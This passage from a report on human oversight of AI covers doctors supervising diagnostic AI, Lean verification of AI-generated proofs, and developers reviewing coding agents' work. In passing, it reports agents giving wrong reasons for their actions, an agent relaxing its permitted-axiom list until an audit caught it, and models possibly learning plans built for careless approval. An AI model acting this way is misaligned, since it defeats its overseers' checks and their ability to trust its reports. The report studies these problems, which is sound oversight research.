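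The drop may have other explanations, because the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random. The patients may have differed between the periods. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in that period, which is also less than before AI was introduced. A loss of skill doesn't easily explain that figure unless the AI failed to make up for it, so changes in patients or workload probably explain part of the drop.

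These two studies are weak evidence that AI will make overseers generally less competent. But they raise a problem for the medical trials, because the doctors in those trials had trained largely without AI. If the next generation learns less because AI does more of the work, trials with today's doctors will overestimate how well people can oversee AI later.

### Rare and serious errors

People often keep a human in charge because they fear a rare disaster, but the trials are too small to show how well a human prevents one. If a system makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 consultations, a trial with 60 scenarios has only about a 6% chance of including such a mistake. Even if no dangerous mistake occurred in 60 scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

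Researchers can plant errors in the AI's advice, as Qazi and colleagues did, but trials with many planted errors may overestimate how often people catch errors in practice. A doctor who receives bad advice in half of her cases has good reason to become suspicious. After several hundred good recommendations in a row, she would have little reason to examine the next one closely, and paying her to stay vigilant would be expensive.

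Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight. In the AMIE study, supervisors made the diagnoses worse in 13 scenarios and better in four. Their edits would still have done more good than harm if the average improvement mattered to patients more than 3.25 times as much as the average deterioration. That could be true if, for example, one edit caught a heart attack and most of the harmful edits only removed an unlikely diagnosis from the list. The ratings of diagnostic quality don't show whether the edits did more good than harm in this sense.

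A supervisor can also prevent harm without improving the diagnosis. Supervisors in the AMIE study often added to the note that the patient needed more urgent or more specialised care. A doctor who sends a patient to hospital because something seems wrong may save her life even if the diagnosis in the note is mistaken, but a trial that scores only the diagnosis would not measure this benefit.

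## Mathematics: checking proofs too long to read

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof, even one that would take a person years to read, whereas nobody can review a million medical consultations to find the few that went badly wrong. Mathematics is therefore a good place to see how far people can oversee a system that knows more than they do. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that had been open for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians had to decide which results to accept.

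### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a precise formal language. The results in this section use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013. Its users share a library called Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have reviewed.

In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. A whole number is even if it is twice a whole number, so a proof that 6 is even consists of the number 3 and a check that 2 × 3 is 6. If an AI system supplied 4 instead, the check would fail. A proof that every multiple of 4 is even is a recipe that takes 4*k* and returns 2*k*, because 2 × 2*k* = 4*k*. Longer proofs feed the results of some recipes into others, and Lean checks that each recipe receives the kind of object it needs.

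A small program called the kernel does this checking. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), explains that the design suits AI because people have to trust only the kernel, not whoever wrote the proof. As in an interactive proof, the checker can know far less than the prover. If the kernel works correctly, a proof it accepts shows that the statement follows from Lean's axioms, which are assumed without proof. Three axioms are standard in Mathlib, but an author can add others or use a placeholder for a missing step, so reviewers have Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on.

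The kernel itself can have bugs. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs that year, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. A separately written checker, nanoda, missed the errors too, so even separately written checkers can share a mistake.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the checkers that Lean's developers added in response. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, as long as ordinary set theory is. Bugs in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause errors, so the developers translated it into another programming language as a further check. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), con-leche's creator says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug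 in Lean without being asked to.

### Validity, meaning and significance

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) separates three questions that people often conflate when they call a proof verified: whether the derivation is valid, whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original question, and whether the result is new and important. The kernel checks only the first. The second requires a statement audit, in which someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language compares the formal statement with the original question.

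Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easily a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. An obvious way to write it in Lean is to say that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false.

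People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If an author accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number could meet both conditions. The theorem would then be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

Small projects can divide this work quite simply. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a paper on estimating models of physical systems from data, describes how an AI assistant helped to write the Lean code while the researchers checked that its statements matched their own results. The year's larger releases differed in who did this checking, and when:

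| Release in 2026 | Form of the proof | Who had examined the meaning | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: unit distance problem | Ordinary mathematical argument | Five mathematicians, who rewrote it | Accepted within weeks |
| August: ten results | Lean proofs of all ten | AI agents, according to OpenAI's records | One result still disputed after four weeks |
| October: 722 manuscripts | About 45% with some Lean code | For many papers, nobody had systematically | Three withdrawn within a day, none with Lean code |
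| November: Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | Experts, before the proof existed | Certified within about a day |

### May: five mathematicians rewrite a proof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected the answer to grow only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements with more such pairs than expected, by a factor that grows like a fixed power of *n*.

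The same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves. They also traced its main ideas to earlier work. Because they understood the argument, they could answer all three questions. It was valid and addressed Erdős's problem, and Gowers thought it deserved publication in a leading journal.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this quick verdict with the later dispute over Connes's conjecture. The comparison is a little unfair, since the five experts had presumably seen the argument before the announcement. Review by five experts also takes a lot of their time. If they had spent just one day each on every one of October's 722 manuscripts, they would have needed 3,610 person-days, or about 16 years of work for one person.

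### August: short statements with unfamiliar definitions

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. The company put the statements in separate files so that readers could examine them without reading the proofs.

Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs took up 21,581,745 bytes and the statements 56,901, so the proofs were 379 times as long. Anyone who only wanted to know what OpenAI had proved could skip 99.7% of the text. The statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture, for example, was 223 lines long.

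But those 223 lines are hard to read. Across all twelve statement files, OpenAI introduced 218 definitions of its own instead of using Mathlib's. Someone has to compare each one with its usual meaning, and that may take a specialist in the field who also reads Lean. Counting bytes therefore understates the work. Counting definitions is also imprecise, because some are much harder to check than others.

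Kallel and El Louadi list six ways in which a formal statement can fail to match the intended question:

- The order of "for every" and "there is" may be wrong. Thomas Hales's work on the densest packing of spheres bounded the density within a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*. The number *c* could differ between packings, but the intended statement needed one *c* for all of them.
- The author may have replaced the question with a more convenient one. Hales's project used finite containers instead of a limit, so someone had to check that the original claim followed.
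- The author may have written new definitions of standard terms, as OpenAI did.
- The statement may cover too few cases.
- An object may meet a condition formally, while people doubt that it is the object they had in mind.
- In computer science, a result may depend on the author's own model of a computer. OpenAI's statement about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40 local definitions, including its own version of the class NP.

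Auditing OpenAI's Lean definition of property (T), one of the conditions in Connes's conjecture, takes some knowledge of the subject. The property concerns all the ways in which a group, a type of algebraic structure, can act on certain spaces. The Lean definition considers only spaces up to a certain size, so a group could meet the definition without having the property if it fails only on a larger space. But if a countable group fails on any space, it also fails on one small enough for the definition to include, so the restriction is harmless for the groups that Connes had in mind.

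### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that any group with property (T) and infinite conjugacy classes can be recovered from an algebra that mathematicians build from it. The second condition implies, for example, that only the identity commutes with every element. OpenAI's counterexample consists of two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

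Within a day, J. L. Nielsen published a critique claiming that one of the groups met neither condition. An OpenAI mathematician rejected it, and other readers found an apparent mistake in its group theory. The critique also seemed to be machine-generated. On 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the dispute unresolved. In mid-September, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) shared the critique's abstract.

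Kallel and El Louadi put the dispute in their fifth category. They acknowledge that the formal theorem contains the condition on conjugacy classes and defines it in the standard way, but they consider it uncertain whether the lemmas (intermediate results) that establish the condition apply to the group OpenAI actually used.

This part of their argument is mistaken. The kernel already checks that each lemma applies to the object the proof uses it on. If the theorem includes the condition and the condition is defined correctly, a sound kernel will not accept a proof for a group that doesn't meet it, so a reader does not have to check the lemmas as well.

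The Chinese journalist 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, lists three possible explanations for the failure that Nielsen alleged. The first is that the code proves the conditions for only part of the group, but the kernel rules this out. The second is that the group in the code differs from the one in OpenAI's accompanying explanation. That would make the explanation wrong, but any pair of groups that meets the conditions disproves the conjecture. The third is that the code defines property (T) wrongly, which a statement audit would need to check.

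Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and they compiled without errors. If these objections and OpenAI's theorem concerned the same group and used the same definitions, Lean would have proved a contradiction. More likely, they concern different objects. The counterexample therefore stands unless Lean's kernel or one of the statement's definitions is wrong. By late August, other laboratories' models had produced at least two more counterexamples, though these could share mistakes.

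The dispute still shows a problem for oversight. A specialist could probably have answered the remaining question about the definitions in a few days, but Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that one had. Some participants asked language models which side was right.

### October: what the Lean code covered

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

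None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. The error is thus of a kind that formal checking can prevent, although three withdrawals are too few to compare the error rates of checked and unchecked papers. The Xena Project post reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, while DeMillo and Lipton count 162 machine-checked papers, or 22%.

A paper may come with Lean code that does not check its main result. The Xena Project post reports that, of 290 theorems with code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily think the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

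In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with a Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the central theorem, which establishes one counterexample, while the papers state that there are infinitely many. The machine-checked theorem is enough to disprove the conjecture, but not to establish everything in the papers.

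### November: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files containing 17,374,215 lines. Someone who read a line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish.

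People had to read much less to know what Alpöge had proved. Mathlib already contained the statement, which takes up only a few lines. In ordinary notation, it is:

If *s* is a complex number other than 1 or a negative even integer, and ζ(*s*) = 0, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Buzzard's post had proposed four criteria for trusting a Lean proof eight days before the release. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies them:

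1. The formal statement must match the original question. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined Mathlib's version.
2. The code must compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code must prove that statement and not another one with the same name. Volunteers made a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
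4. The proof must be valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. Using an export also kept any malicious code in the original files away from the checkers.

The experts' work on the first criterion had uncovered a problem at *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires a value for every input, so Mathlib's definition assigns one. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this value. If the value had been 0, the hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Other mathematicians showed that it was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes *s* = 1.

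The few lines also rely on many definitions. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records 51,692 declarations in an exported file with the Riemann hypothesis, four related theorems and everything their statements require. Nobody had to audit all of these that day, because reviewers and users of Mathlib had worked with its definitions for years. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. The four related theorems need a separate audit because Alpöge's release contains its own formal statements of them.

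Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks. The con-leche checker accepted the full proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, while nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80. An older version of con-leche declined the proof because it did not support one of the constructions in it, but the current version supports that construction. Sutherland published the files and instructions so that anyone with a powerful enough computer could repeat the checks.

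A critic called Nielsen, apparently the same person as in the Connes dispute, objected that a geometric condition inside the proof was simply defined as "true". Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, confirmed this after compiling the archive for 52 hours on a 20-core machine. But the empty definition does not invalidate the theorem. A proof that 5 = 2 + 3 is still correct if someone adds the pointless remark that "true" is true. Schiller traced all of the roughly 1.48 million items that the final theorem uses and found no step that unpacks the empty condition to get information from it.

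Alpöge himself had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof. Five days later, a version about 150 times shorter appeared, along with guides for human readers. Mathematicians could therefore be confident that the hypothesis was true before anyone could explain the whole proof.

### Can software audit a statement?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that software cannot take over statement audits, even in principle. Proving that a formal statement matches an informal question would require first expressing the question formally, and someone would then have to check that this second version was faithful. That check is the same problem again, so at some point a person has to judge what the words mean.

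The argument does rule out a formal proof that a statement is faithful. But a human auditor does not provide such a proof either, because she reads both versions and makes a judgment. A language model can do the same, and only tests can show whether it is more or less accurate than a specialist. Researchers could plant errors in statements and compare how many the model and the specialist each find.

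Software can already do parts of the job. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes an AI audit in which the model is prompted to look for subtle errors and for surprisingly simple proofs or disproofs. A proof or disproof that simple would suggest that the statement is wrong, and the kernel can check it. There is plenty for such methods to catch. 梦晨 mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including false and empty statements.

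Automated checks also have gaps. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which software listed the axioms a theorem relied on. The list would reveal an unproved axiom, but not an unproved assumption that an author had written into the theorem itself ("if this holds, then…"). An AI agent once relaxed the list of permitted axioms, and an audit caught the change fourteen minutes later.

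The machine-checked classification of finite simple groups is a harder case than the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. In October, the company Axiom Math published a Lean version, but its statement depends on roughly 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. The Xena Project post says that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that fit none of the infinite families on the list.

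The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom could prove it. If a mistaken definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would have been false and unprovable. But a proof does not rule out a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would be trivial to prove. Software could test for some mistakes of this kind, for example by confirming that the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements.

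How long an audit takes depends heavily on which definitions already exist. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if specialists have *H* hours to spare in a given period and each audit takes *a* hours, they can audit only *H*/*a* results, and that nothing pushes *a* towards zero. The Riemann hypothesis is an exception because people had already done most of the audit. Every definition added to a trusted library shortens later audits.

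Their point still holds for research that needs new concepts. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Using AI to produce such definitions quickly would help only if people could trust them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

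### Does a proof have to be understood?

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people trust a theorem because mathematicians read its proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. A long formal derivation that nobody reads goes through none of this, so they thought it could not earn the same trust.

DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in November 2026, after OpenAI's October release. First, they say, a formal statement can miss the intended question. They recall that Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces (corners minus edges plus faces equals 2) fails for a solid with a hole through it, and that mathematicians took about a hundred years to define the right class of solids. Second, people have to trust the checker, the software that runs it and the computer underneath. Third, a proof that nobody can read gives people no ideas to use elsewhere.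 They propose that anyone with an important AI-generated result should present it at a mathematical meeting and answer questions.

Their first objection is the reason for statement audits, though Euler's case shows that human proofs have the same problem. The second is valid because a kernel can fail, but the alternative is human readers, who also make mistakes. According to Fukui, the referees of Hales's sphere-packing proof were reportedly "99% certain" it was correct but could not check all its computations. Hales then led a project that checked the proof by machine. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, found an error in one of his important papers years after publication. He concluded that human readers do not check a trusted author's technical arguments in detail, and turned to machine-checked mathematics.

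Formalization can also expose mistakes. Fukui, a psychiatrist and amateur mathematician, had written a proof that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. When he tried to formalize it on a reviewer's advice, he had to state in Lean a claim that his argument had passed over, and he saw that he had never proved it. His paper was unpublished, so the mistake is not evidence about the quality of published mathematics.

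DeMillo and Lipton cite OpenAI's withdrawal of papers as a sign that the automated process is fragile. But the withdrawn papers had no Lean code, so they are better evidence for machine checking than against it. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts this.

The third objection is stronger. Someone who knows only that a theorem is true can use the result, but not the method behind it. Understanding also helps with oversight, because a mathematician who reads a proof closely may notice that a definition is strange, as Kallel and El Louadi point out. Machine checking removes this chance to notice problems in a theorem's statement, so someone has to check the statement deliberately.

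Trust in the Riemann proof depended on people who had examined the statement, written several checkers and repeated the checks on their own machines, but had not read the proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that trust in mathematics has a social basis, but that trust turned out not to require a human to understand every step.

### What mathematicians ask for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, calls for both human and machine checks. Human authors should disclose the tools they use and remain solely responsible for the correctness of their papers. Mathematical organisations should set standards for AI-generated results, which might include human descriptions of the central arguments and, where appropriate, formal verification. The declaration also insists on peer-reviewed publication and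 says press releases and blog posts cannot replace it.

A human description would have helped little in deciding within a day whether Alpöge's proof was valid. For the August results, a human audit of the statements was more urgent. The declaration does not list such an audit separately, though it does warn about errors in translating between formal and human concepts. Kallel and El Louadi propose making this audit a named and preferably paid job, and recording who did it.

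In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a second declaration, accusing the technology industry of a "severe misalignment" with their field (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replies that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed before. He argues that mathematicians might need to work together to interpret an AI system's proof, as they already do with some human proofs.

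### What does not carry over

Machine checking works well in mathematics partly because a theorem follows from its assumptions alone. A medical diagnosis also depends on whether a scan is clear, a laboratory has mixed up two samples or a patient has forgotten to mention a drug. Fukui notes that a computer can repeat a medical study's analysis, but that repeating it does not show whether the study measured what it was supposed to.

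Mathematicians can also often agree on the exact question before anyone answers it. In law, people may disagree about what "reasonable care" means, and the court has to settle the meaning as part of the case. In policy, people may agree on the likely effects of a new tax and still disagree about whether those effects are worth having, which no formal statement can settle.

Mathematicians can also wait for another checker to finish or for someone to audit a definition, while a doctor may have to treat a patient within minutes, and city officials may have to order an evacuation before they know where a storm will land. A correct proof stays correct, but a treatment that worked last year may fail against a new strain of a disease.

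Finally, anyone can download Alpöge's proof and check it without permission. Medical and legal records are often confidential, and the people with access to them may have reasons to defend the original decision.

Software can check some decisions in these fields mechanically, such as whether a prescription stays below the maximum dose or a benefits office applied its income limit correctly. Kallel and El Louadi warn against reporting that a decision passed such a check as if that settled a question of meaning. Suppose a benefits office refuses a woman's claim because her records show that she lives with her brother, and a program verifies that the refusal follows from the rules. If her brother moved out a year ago, the program is right about the rules, but she still has good grounds to challenge the refusal.

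## Software and research: what reviewers do in practice

Most everyday software comes without a formal proof. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, so developers still have to decide how much of an AI system's code to read. Many now make this decision about code written by agents, AI systems that plan a task, edit files and run commands on their own.

### What developers read and what they skip

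*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers who used agents at work at least once a week. The researchers held the interviews in July and August 2025 and did not watch anyone work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

Most of the oversight took place before or after the agent worked. Beforehand, developers wrote instructions, limited what the agent could delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never set out to read its reasoning. They often noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers could get by with so little monitoring because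 small tasks finish quickly, so the finding may not hold for the longer jobs that agents do now.

How closely developers read the finished code depended on its purpose. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that knowledge when they made decisions. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. To save time, developers used four rules of thumb:

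- If the agent's plan looks right, its work is probably right too.
- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
- A quick look at the changes, or at the agent's summary of them, will reveal any problem.
- In unfamiliar territory, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

The first rule fails when an agent departs from its plan. One developer said that agents gave a wrong reason for their actions about 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident when they did. The second rule depends on how good the tests are. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some faulty programs passed every test that students wrote for them. One developer suggested that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. Checking only the tests resembles a statement audit in mathematics, but tests cover only a sample of cases, while a formal theorem covers all of them.

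The fourth rule matters most when the reviewer knows less than the AI. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought it looked fine, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although agreement adds little if both make the same mistakes.

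Checking everything is not always better. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

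In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies design agents weakens the oversight they depend on. An agent produces more information than its user can follow and keeps asking for approval, so the user starts to approve without reading. With less to do, the user loses track of the work and gradually loses the skill to judge it. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, models may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval even more likely.

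The evidence for these steps varies in strength. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. Training on users' reactions could plausibly reward the wrong behaviour, though Mitchell and colleagues describe this effect only as a potential one. They also cite an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote, and developers' accounts of boredom and fatigue. A study of essay writing found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent. A direct test would follow overseers for months and measure how many errors they caught. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research of this kind.

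The best reply to the concern that oversight weakens the overseer is that people may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. But people can get better at checking, as the raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment seem to have done. Those raters had to judge each sentence themselves, which gave them practice that someone who only clicks "approve" doesn't get. The effect on overseers therefore probably depends on how much checking their job involves.

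Several proposed remedies would add such practice. Overseers could record their own view before they see the agent's, and regularly do some of the work without AI. Employers could plant known errors and send anyone who misses them for a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this would also be a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

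### More code and fewer comments

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield measured how people review code in 2,135 open-source projects, most of them run by AI developers (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). They counted pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that others can review before the project adopts them. They compared early 2024, before the coding agents they could detect were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

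| | January–March 2024 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines submitted per quarter by a typical regular contributor | 6,260 | 17,720 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, no AI use detected | 3.96 | about 1.8 (June) |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, AI use detected | – | about 1.4 (June) |
| Share of adopted pull requests from very high-volume accounts | 4.7% | 15.2% |

A typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code, while comments per line fell by more than half. The share of pull requests that another person reviewed hardly changed. It was around 80% where the researchers detected no AI use and typically about eight percentage points lower where they did, but this gap disappeared when they weighted projects by number of contributors instead of number of pull requests.

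Review was much rarer for the 42 accounts that had at least 300 pull requests adopted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end. Among projects active throughout, the typical figure was 40%. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may run older kinds of automation.

Reviewers seem to have spread a similar amount of commentary over far more code. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line attracts 36% to 46% as many comments, the total number of comments is about the same or slightly higher. This calculation is rough because it combines figures for different groups of contributors.

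Reviewers may leave fewer comments per line for reasons other than less understanding. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would comment on. An AI reviewer may also have raised a problem first, or the code may have needed fewer corrections. The comparison between code with and without AI is uncertain too, because many AI tools leave no trace, so the 17% of pull requests with detectable AI use is a minimum.

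### Errors that nobody noticed

Interviews can show how developers decide what to skip, but developers can describe only the errors they know about. The developer who released a feature in Go could not have reported a bug that neither they nor their users had noticed. Developers may also remember being more careful than they were.

A project's records show whether someone commented on a change, but not whether a silent reviewer understood it. Later repairs reveal some of the errors that reviewers missed. An error that nobody finds leaves the same record as correct code, so the number of known bugs can fall because the software improved or because checking got worse.

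Planted errors give a more direct measure of how many errors reviewers miss, and comparing the findings of two reviewers who work separately can too. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second reviewer caught half of the errors the first found. If the second also caught half of all errors, the total is about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. This assumes that they miss errors independently. If both overlook the same kind of error, as two people who don't know the Go programming language might, the estimate will be too low.

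### Too much to read, or too hard to understand

Reviewers can miss errors because they have too much code to read or because they don't understand it. Suppose agents write 10,000 lines a week, and a team has time to read 4,000 carefully. If it catches 80% of the errors in those lines, it catches 32% overall, and doubling the team would raise this to 64%. Now suppose another team reads everything but also catches only 32%, because none of its members knows the software library that the code uses. Adding more reviewers who don't know the library would help very little.

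An employer could distinguish these causes by giving reviewers as much time as they want for a random sample. If they then catch nearly all the errors, they were short of time. If they still miss most of them, they need different expertise or a different way of checking.

Bodkin and colleagues expect AI to produce more than people can oversee long before it writes things that experts cannot understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The interviews include examples of both problems, and one can lead to the other. Developers found agents' code harder to follow because they had not written it themselves. Splitting a job into small pieces made each piece easier to review, but developers felt they had to reread it all whenever the agent revised its work.

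### Testing whether people understand their own work

Because review records cannot show understanding, Bodkin and colleagues propose asking developers directly, in what they call a comprehension audit. They designed it for leading AI companies, where AI now does much of the work of building new AI systems. The process has six stages:

1. Auditors with expert qualifications join the company for an extended period and learn how its systems work.
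2. They follow its code changes, experiments and releases, and look for signs of declining attention, such as more code with fewer comments.
3. They choose a piece of work to audit, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They make some choices at random.
4. They study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the people responsible explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions.
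5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, which the team can appeal. After a fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. A department that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything.
6. A review board looks for trends across audits and updates the standards.

To pass, the team needs at least one member to adequately answer each question about the design, how the software behaves and how the team did the work. Someone must also show that the team properly considered the main findings and the analysis of results. Different people can answer different questions, but they must have already understood the answers when they approved the work. Nobody has to explain the inner causes of a model's behaviour, since the whole industry understands these poorly.

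Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional team whose program tests different versions of a model and sends the best one to other teams. The team explains the design well. When the auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early, the team leader says the program excludes that run. In fact, it fills in the missing scores with the median from completed runs, so it could pick a version whose run never finished. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit even though people had reviewed every change.

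In a second fictional case, an engineer discards a strange test result, repeats the test and reports the new score. The engineer admits they can't justify this, but the team passes with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the audit tests understanding, not scientific judgment. A team can therefore pass with flawed work if it understands that work. It can also pass if the auditors never ask about the part with the error.

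Random audits are better at detecting a widespread problem than a rare one. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Even then, the auditors may not have examined the one project that could do serious harm.

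The audit also doesn't help people understand work that is beyond them. It can only stop that work, as intended, which gives a company racing its competitors a reason to weaken the standard. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access may be reluctant to fail a team.

Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the method at an AI company. They propose a three-month trial of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They note that finding no gaps could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audit missed what they did not understand. Auditing a few volunteers on projects they had not worked on would help show which was true.

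### Judging which research is worth doing

Reviewers of research must also decide whether an idea is worth pursuing, often before there are any results to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make this judgment about AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. In each of the remaining 92 pairs, the proposal with the higher score counted as the right choice.

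The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure from the scores of researchers outside the pair that had supplied the answer. In the 50 cases where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The models' accuracy figures are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even 60% is not clearly better than guessing.

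Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions, choosing correctly in 69% of them. If these were part of the 92, it chose correctly in only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it.

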